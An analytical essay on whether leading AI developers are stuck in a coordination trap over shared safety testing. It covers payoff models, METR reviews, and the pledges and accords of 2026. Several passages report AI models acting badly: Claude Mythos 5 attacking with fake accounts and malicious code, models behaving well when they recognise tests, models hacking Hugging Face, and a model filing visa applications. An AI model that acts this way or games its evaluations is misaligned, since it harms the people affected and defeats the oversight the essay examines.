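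Giving a company time to fix problems before publication makes sense when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. It is harder to justify when the finding is that the company broke its own safety rules. Dividing the work by expertise makes good use of scarce evaluators, but if only one evaluator looks at each part, nobody can check that evaluator's judgement.

Meeting the Forum's conditions would take many more evaluators. Three six-person teams at each of six developers would be 108 people, about three times METR's staff. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would also exclude some of the people who know frontier AI best, because they have worked at the companies or have friends there. So in the short run, there is a trade-off between making evaluation independent and making it widespread. Many of the signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain from more of this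 work, though that isn't a reason to reject their conditions.

### What outside reviewers could establish

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which AI models act against their developer's intentions, was low. METR's staff reviewed this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

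METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. It also saw examples, left out of the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

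Reviewers who read a company's internal report can find gaps in its argument and see what it has kept from the public, but they can't find much that the company itself missed. A shared format that reduced the review to "risk: low" would also hide the most important part, that the reassurance came mostly from the model's limited capabilities and could disappear with the next model.

METR had a similar problem with Anthropic's previous report. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low, but only because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a no.

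METR had much better access when it examined the same kind of risk in the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reviewers would have had trouble reaching that judgement from a published summary.

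Better access doesn't solve the problem of models that behave well because they recognise a test. UK AISI (2026) replayed the July incident in simulations and found that newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 but more often said they were being tested. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

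A model's claim that it is being tested doesn't excuse bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation, though good behaviour is harder to interpret.

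Suppose one model in five is dangerous, safe models pass a test 95 percent of the time, and dangerous ones pass 30 percent of the time. A model that passes then has about a 7 percent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models detect the test half the time, and always pass when they do, that chance rises to 15 percent. If they always detect it, the chance is 21 percent, no better than before the test. The share of all models that pass also rises, from 82 to 96 percent, so the industry appears to be getting safer.

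Tests are hard to disguise. UK AISI put an AI agent in a closed-off test environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people running it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. A test may become easier to recognise, and so less reliable, as more developers adopt it, because later models are more likely to have seen descriptions of it in training.

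### A weak test that everybody uses

If developers all rely on the same test, they all miss the flaws it can't detect. In the example of rivals testing each other's models, five independent tests together had an 83 percent chance of finding a hidden flaw. If all five rivals run the same test, and repeating it reveals nothing new, the chance is only 30 percent. A common standard should therefore set a minimum and leave developers room for their own tests.

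A weak test may also be hard to replace. In "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard layout had survived despite being inferior. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of work.

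Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990) that the Navy study was badly designed and that Dvorak, who stood to profit, may have been involved in it. A more careful government study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining. They also argued that when a better standard is worth much more than the cost of switching, someone can usually profit by organising the switch. An old standard's survival is therefore weak evidence that people are stuck with a bad one.

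They were probably right about keyboards, which anyone can compare by timing typists. Safety tests are harder to compare. If one misses a rare danger, nobody may find out for years, so the inventor of a better test can't easily prove its worth and profit from it.

Replacing a standard can also be riskier than adopting one. Suppose all six developers use a test that gives each of them a benefit of 0.3 per fellow adopter, or 1.5 in total. A better test would cost the same to run and give 0.4 per fellow adopter, but switching costs 0.3. If all six switch, each gets 1.7 after the switching cost. If only five switch, each of them gets 1.3, less than before. The sixth would then have good reason to follow, but the others may stay with the worse test unless they are sure it will. In the original example, four developers could start together and gain even if nobody joined them. Developers could reduce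 this problem by giving each version of the standard an expiry date from the start.

AI tests lose their usefulness quickly, which makes permanent lock-in less likely. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had already saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, so they could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A standard fixed then would have been a poor test of agents that work for hours with software tools. Lock-in is probably a bigger danger for access rules, risk levels and report formats, which a developer can keep using long after they stop being informative.

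Ajeya Cotra, who investigates AI companies for METR, thinks the science is too immature for outsiders to just verify safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there is no settled way to measure the risk of people losing control of AI, and that training may have only taught models to do well on the existing benchmarks. She expects the industry will probably need shared technical standards, but wants companies and investigators to publish much more evidence first. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones.

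Developers could still agree now on what each assessment must disclose. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the system tested, its tools, the methods used to bring out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Agreeing on disclosures would make reports easier to compare without committing everyone to today's tests.

### When more adoption is better

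An islander in Diamond's model finds out what a coconut is worth by eating it, but customers and the public may rely on a safety report without ever learning whether the test would have caught a serious danger. Developers can therefore benefit from a widely recognised test even if it is bad.

Suppose that, for each developer, existing checks prevent harm worth 2 to the public, and that people drop these checks once the developer has passed the shared test. The shared test prevents harm worth 4*q*, where *q* is the share of dangerous flaws it catches. If all six developers adopt it and there is no queue, each gains 0.7, so the total effect per developer is

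0.7 + 4*q* − 2.

This is positive only if *q* is above 0.325, and the public gains only if *q* is above 0.5. If developers adopted a test that catches 20 percent of dangerous flaws, they would solve their coordination problem and gain 0.7 each, but the public would be less safe and lose 1.2 for each developer that adopted it.

Even a weak test could help by catching a few more flaws if people kept the existing checks. But people may drop some of those checks because of the shared test, so Diamond's conclusion that more activity is better needs a further condition here. The shared test must prevent more harm than the dropped checks would have.

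## What the record of adoption shows

The payoffs in the six-developer example are invented, so they can't show whether real developers are in a coordination trap. It is easier to find out what they have done. Until recently, they shared few safety tests. In September 2026, six large companies promised to hire outside auditors, and three of the six were already planning a common standards body.

### How many developers use the same tests

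The 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, compared five leading developers. All five had reported scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The most widely shared test of safety and related qualities was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and only three developers reported it. At most two developers reported each of four other well-known tests of this kind, and one developer reported no such tests.

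A test that all five developers report allows ten pairwise comparisons, one that three report allows three, and one that two report allows one. A test that only its own developer uses allows none, however good it is. All five developers said they also ran other tests of their own, so nobody could compare most of their testing across developers.

The 2025 edition still described standard evaluations of this kind as rare among major developers. The 2026 edition found that almost all of these developers reported capability scores, but that their safety reporting remained patchy.

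Every developer came to report MMLU scores without a negotiated agreement. A developer with a good score could advertise it, and the test cost very little to run. Curi reports that parts of today's evaluation systems grew out of efforts to market new models. So developers can settle on a common test on their own when each gains from using it even if no one else does. They haven't done this for safety, which suggests that a developer who adopts a safety test alone gains too little to cover its cost. This condition is necessary for a coordination trap, but it also holds in a prisoner's dilemma.

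Fewer developers report on the more serious dangers. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, graded seven companies. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological or cyber attacks. Even if those three had run identical tests, outsiders could have compared only three of the 21 possible pairs of companies.

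The Foundation Model Transparency Index, also based at Stanford, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, partly because the questions and the set of companies changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum scored near the middle. The researchers suggested that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to lead. If customers treated silence as a sign of bad results, more of these companies should have scored near the top.

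There are fewer examples of outside access to developers' systems. METR's assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 is probably the closest thing to a shared evaluation so far, since one evaluator examined the same kind of risk at four companies. But access still depends mostly on developers' consent. A committee of the British House of Commons listed ten gaps in AI regulation in *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), including the government's lack of legal powers to access models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims.

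### What companies did after earlier pledges

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out in July 2025. By early August, 26 organisations had signed it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which also applies to companies that don't sign.

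The code requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them thoroughly and, in most cases, to use independent outside evaluators. It doesn't require every developer to run the same tests, and a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator may go without one. The code's many signatories have therefore adopted only part of a shared evaluation standard.

Purely voluntary pledges have a mixed record. Of the 16 companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, ten had done so by the end of 2025, according to METR's list of published frameworks. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded 16 companies on promises they had made in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was 53 percent. The average for protecting model weights, the files that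 would let a thief run a model, was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

These grades depend on what companies disclosed, so a company that improved its security and told nobody would have scored badly. Even so, companies seem to keep a promise more often when keeping it produces a document that anyone can look for. This matters for the promises of autumn 2026, because outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor but not whether the audit is any good.

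### The proposals of summer 2026

In June, Amodei called for regulating AI like aircraft, with mandatory testing and auditing, and for letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would examine frontier models before release and could slow the industry if needed (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that oversees American brokers.

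Altman wanted a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). By mid-July, the heads of three leading developers all wanted outsiders to check frontier models, but each wanted a different kind of organisation to do it, much like players in the coordination game called the battle of the sexes.

In July, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would test models with help from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The regulator might have established shared evaluation standards, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration, and the plan stalled.

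Pressure was also growing inside the companies. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international system that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. That would also be true in a stag hunt, so it doesn't justify the headline's description of the situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

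Meanwhile, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and UK AISI found in July that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and proposed a voluntary system for reporting such incidents, according to Curi.

### September

Early in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. His proposals included independent safety evaluations and common standards, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down*. The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

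Work on common standards had started earlier and moved more slowly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei spoke, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a body based on Hassabis's proposal.

Other companies objected. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to Gold (2026) in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel". The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dispute is about who writes the guardrails for AI and whose interests they protect, not whether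 AI needs them.

The White House preferred that the industry police itself. On 18 September, Curi quoted an official as saying that the top companies "haven't agreed on anything" and that those who thought the situation was so dire were free to slow down their own models. This is not good advice if the companies face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games a company that slows down alone does worse than if it had kept going.

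A week later, the standards body had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three companies planned to set it up without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Stan noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that its enforcement powers were still undefined.

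The Authority would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the working group was discussing whether the Authority should test models itself, which CAISI does now. A shared evaluation standard mostly needs common tests, qualified auditors and reporting rules, so developers that applied the Authority's standards would be adopting one.

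### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The government's December statement names SpaceX instead of xAI.) Zuckerberg had proposed the accord about a week earlier and circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. The text is one page long and originally set no penalties or timetable, according to Stan (2026) in *Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

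Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, give its oversight staff enough authority, let a third party evaluate it, and have independent board members review its progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only a start.

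The government then set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its first action followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). In October, the task force told companies to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

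On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan lists.

| Deadline | What each company has promised | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large the team is |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Which auditor, and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
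| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards are |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that the company is keeping its promises | Whether the meeting takes place by then |

The promises are still voluntary. The controls are supposed to cover certain "critical areas", which nobody has fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

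Six auditors and six sets of internal standards are not a shared evaluation standard, because the auditors may run different tests with different access. The companies could keep every promise in the accord without any of them adopting a shared standard.

The accord could still become part of one. If the Authority certifies auditors and writes common tests, the six companies could hire only certified auditors and have them run those tests. UK AISI offers another route. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), the institute says it wants to help companies establish good practices that could later inform formal standards, but it isn't trying to make them compulsory.

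### Who signed what

In December, several developers also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten general principles for responsible AI that came out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. The companies' choices vary a good deal between initiatives.

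| Company | EU code, August 2025 | Planned Standards Authority | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | No known role | Did not sign | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | No known role | Did not sign | Not named |
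| xAI | Signed one chapter | No known role | Signed | Not named |
| Meta | Refused | Reportedly opposed | Signed | Not named |
| Nvidia | Did not sign | No known role | Signed | Signed |

Microsoft is absent from the accord, but in December it called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (Microsoft, 2026). Meta reportedly opposed an organisation that might set common tests and then drafted an accord that doesn't require any. It looks like Meta was trying to avoid a real standard, but it could also have worried, as Gomez did, about three rivals writing the rules.

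At least five of these eight companies support each of the EU code, the accord and the Dumfries principles. In the six-developer example, four adopters are enough to make adoption worthwhile, so the trap would have ended in 2025 if signing a pledge counted as adoption. The companies have had enough partners willing to sign pledges, but they have lacked a common set of tests to apply.

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are known to be planning a shared testing Authority. With the example's payoffs, three adopters each lose 0.2, so they would need a fourth developer to avoid a loss. If the three founders used the Authority's tests for a year or two without any other developer joining, that would suggest that the burden of adoption is smaller, or its benefits larger, than in the example, and that these three were never in a trap that they needed other developers to escape.

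### Three explanations and what they predict

At least three explanations could account for the sudden movement in September.

If the developers were in a coordination trap, a change in expectations would be enough to get them to adopt the standards. Public statements might lead each developer to adopt by convincing it that enough others would, even though the tests cost as much as before and nobody had threatened a penalty.

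If the developers are free-riding, they sign because signing is easy and pleases the government, then do as little as the wording allows. They would do this even if they had more confidence in their rivals.

A common shock changes the payoffs themselves. In the six-developer example, where adoption costs 0.8, suppose that after a series of incidents a developer that doesn't test can expect to lose 0.9 from lawsuits, lost customers and tougher laws. Adopting then leaves it 0.1 better off than not adopting, even if no other developer adopts. The developers adopt at the same time without any agreement, because the same events affect them all.

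| | Coordination trap | Free-riding | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the movement | New expectations about rivals | A cheap way to win goodwill | Incidents, lawsuits or political threats |
| Costs and benefits, for given choices by rivals | Unchanged | Unchanged for testing | Abstaining becomes more costly |
| Compliance without penalties | Strong | Weak | Strong while the pressure lasts |
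| When public attention fades | Adoption continues | Little remains beyond the signatures | Adoption declines |

### How well the explanations fit

The nine hours on 12 September are the best evidence for a coordination trap. Four rivals that seldom agreed endorsed the same position after one of them spoke, although what they stood to lose by slowing down had not changed that Saturday. We would expect this if each had been waiting for the others.

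But they agreed about the pace of development, and making a statement takes little effort. There was no comparable leap on common tests. Three companies had already been talking privately for weeks, so each had some idea of what the others wanted, but they still planned to take months to set up an organisation. Part of this delay is the time it takes to write a standard. But a trap that exists only because companies are unsure about their rivals should weaken once the rivals are talking to each other.

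The companies' requests are also evidence against this explanation. Amodei and Microsoft both want the law to require testing. Such a law would change the payoffs, which is necessary in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas players in a stag hunt need only assurance that the others will cooperate. This evidence is fairly weak, because a law also provides strong assurance, and a company that already tests a lot would like its rivals to bear the same cost.

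The accord's wording is consistent with free-riding. It had no penalties or dates, and even now a company can meet the deadlines with an undemanding auditor. The earlier pledges also suggest that compliance will be uneven. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, cite competition and the pursuit of profit as obstacles, and note that both Anthropic and OpenAI had been heading for potentially record-breaking stock-market offerings. A company about to sell shares has reason both to look responsible and to keep up with its competitors.

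However, free-riding does not explain well why some companies do more than they promised. Anthropic has given METR's staff extensive access that no pledge required, and three companies are planning an organisation that would make their testing easier to compare and shirking easier to spot. A company that only wanted to appear to test its models could have stopped at the accord. The vague wording could also be the result of haste, since the signatories had only about a week to agree on it.

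A common shock explains the timing best. The other two explanations don't easily account for why so much happened in September 2026 rather than a year earlier, when the developers had similar tests and rivals. The incidents explain this fairly well. Duball writes that the Hugging Face hack set off the latest push for safety and led to a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

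The threat of new laws has grown as well. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) examines how California is implementing the frontier AI law it passed in 2025. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it in December, all of which would create a federal evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. Democrats will control Congress from January. These bills came after the accord, so they can't have caused it, but they may affect whether companies comply.

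Political pressure was mixed. Trump dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes" and opposed federal legislation, which made it easier for companies to do nothing. Pressure for stronger laws can also give companies a reason to sign a weak agreement, in the hope that Congress won't regulate them. A shock can therefore lead more companies to sign without making any of them more willing to test.

A shock also fails to explain why companies responded so differently. Microsoft and Amazon faced the same public alarm as the signatories, although they are less directly exposed because much of their AI income comes from selling computing power and other companies' models. More importantly, fear of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to test its models more, but not to use the same tests as its rivals. A shock explains the accord's auditors and internal teams well, but explaining the Standards Authority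 requires some further benefit from acting together, such as comparable results, lower costs, influence over future regulation or, as Gomez suspects, an advantage over smaller competitors.

### Why the autumn's events can't settle it

When a shock and a trap work together, they are very hard to tell apart. In the version of the six-developer example where companies are slightly unsure of the cost, cutting that cost from 0.8 to 0.7 takes adoption from none of the companies to all six. An incident that made abstaining just 0.1 worse would have the same effect. An observer who saw a frightening incident followed by a joint response might conclude that the incident had changed the payoffs enormously, when most of the response came from each company expecting the others to adopt.

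With a shock of 0.9, the same six companies would adopt at the same time whatever the others did. Distinguishing the two cases would require estimates of how much the incidents changed each company's costs and benefits, and there seem to be none. The incidents also changed expectations directly. After the Hugging Face hack, every developer had reason to think its rivals had become more worried.

Free-riding should be easier to distinguish from the other two explanations after the first deadlines, but these had not passed in early December, and the main evidence so far is companies' signatures. Suppose we initially think the three explanations equally likely, and that the chance of six signatures on an accord without penalties is 60 percent in a trap, 80 percent under free-riding and 70 percent after a shock. The signatures then change the probabilities only from 33 percent each to about 29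 percent for a trap, 38 percent for free-riding and 33 percent for a shock.

Real adoption would be much stronger evidence. We might put the chance that all six companies will be publishing results from the same tests a year from now, still without penalties, at 50 percent in a trap, 5 percent under free-riding and 20 percent after a shock. If they did so, the probability of a trap would rise to about 63 percent and that of free-riding would fall to about 8 percent. These inputs are guesses, and treating the explanations as rivals is a simplification, but the difference in strength between the two kinds of evidence doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

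The companies may also be in different situations. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could be in a trap with one another while a fourth company free-rides on their findings and a fifth acts only because it fears a lawsuit. With so few developers and only one autumn to study, researchers cannot average out such differences.

The January deadlines will provide a partial test, because the accord lets the companies choose different auditors and standards. If several choose the same evaluations anyway, they probably see some benefit in sharing them. If they hire auditors who publish little and examine different things, free-riding becomes a more likely explanation, though a rushed deadline and a shortage of qualified auditors could produce much the same result.
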